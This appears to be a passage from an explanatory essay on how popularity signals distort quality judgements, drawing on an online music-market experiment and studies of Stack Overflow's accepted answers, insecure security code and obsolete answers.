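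For most songs, the false popularity became real, because people downloaded the songs that seemed popular. But the very best songs climbed back up the inverted chart over time. Even so, a song's popularity matched its appeal less closely than in the market with true figures, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) suggests why good songs could recover. It examined the choices of about 14,000 users in an earlier version of the market and found that download counts influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

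Suppose 30 of every 100 visitors try the song at the top of the chart and 10 try a better one at the bottom. If 20 percent of listeners download the first song and 70 percent download the second, the first gains six downloads and the second gains seven. The better song will overtake the other, though it may take a long time.

Novices cannot judge an answer the way listeners can judge a song. Suppose a question has two answers, and half of each answer's readers approve it. If the wrong answer starts at the top and gets three times as many readers, it gains three approvals for every one that the right answer gains, and its lead keeps growing. The music market is therefore an encouraging case, because its users could recognize quality without expert knowledge.

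### Accepted answers on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, used to pin the answer that the asker had marked as accepted above answers with more votes. This gave special weight to the judgement of a novice, who had asked because they did not know the answer. Askers could usually tell whether code ran, but were less likely to know whether it was safe or would still work years later.

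In 2021, Stack Overflow stopped pinning accepted answers above the others as part of a project to deal with outdated answers. Until then, an accepted answer could stay first long after a newer one had received far more votes. Only the person who asked the question could change which answer was accepted, and they might have left the site years earlier. Accepted answers still carry a green tick, but votes now determine where they appear by default.

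The change lets many users outvote one beginner, but it does not help if most voters miss the same problem the beginner misses. Security is a good test because an unsafe answer can appear to work. It may, for example, remove a connection error by turning off the check that a server is genuine. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, classified 1,429 Stack Overflow answers containing security-related code.

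| | Insecure answers | Secure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 644 | 785 |
| Average score | 14 | 5 |
| Average views | 36,508 | 18,713 |

Insecure answers scored almost three times as high as secure ones. They also had about twice as many views, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. Dividing average score by average views gives about 0.38 points per 1,000 views for insecure answers and 0.27 for secure ones. Age may explain some of the rest, since older answers have had more time to collect votes and are more likely to use methods that were once standard.

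The comparison shows that a high score does not mean an answer's code is secure, though it does not prove that voters prefer insecure code. A user's reputation was not a reliable guide either, because 34 percent of the answers from highly reputable users were insecure. Giving these users' votes more weight might not solve the problem, since Stack Overflow awards reputation for popular posts on any programming subject.

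Outdated answers are also hard to correct through voting. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that 58.4 percent of the obsolete answers studied were probably already obsolete when first posted. Users had updated only 20.5 percent of the obsolete answers after someone pointed out the problem.

Old votes still count after an answer goes out of date. Suppose an outdated answer has 200 points and a correct new one gains 40 a year. Even if nobody votes for the old answer again, the new one needs five years to catch up. In 2022, Stack Overflow added a sorting option that gives recent votes more weight, which shortens the wait if recent voters know the old answer is wrong.
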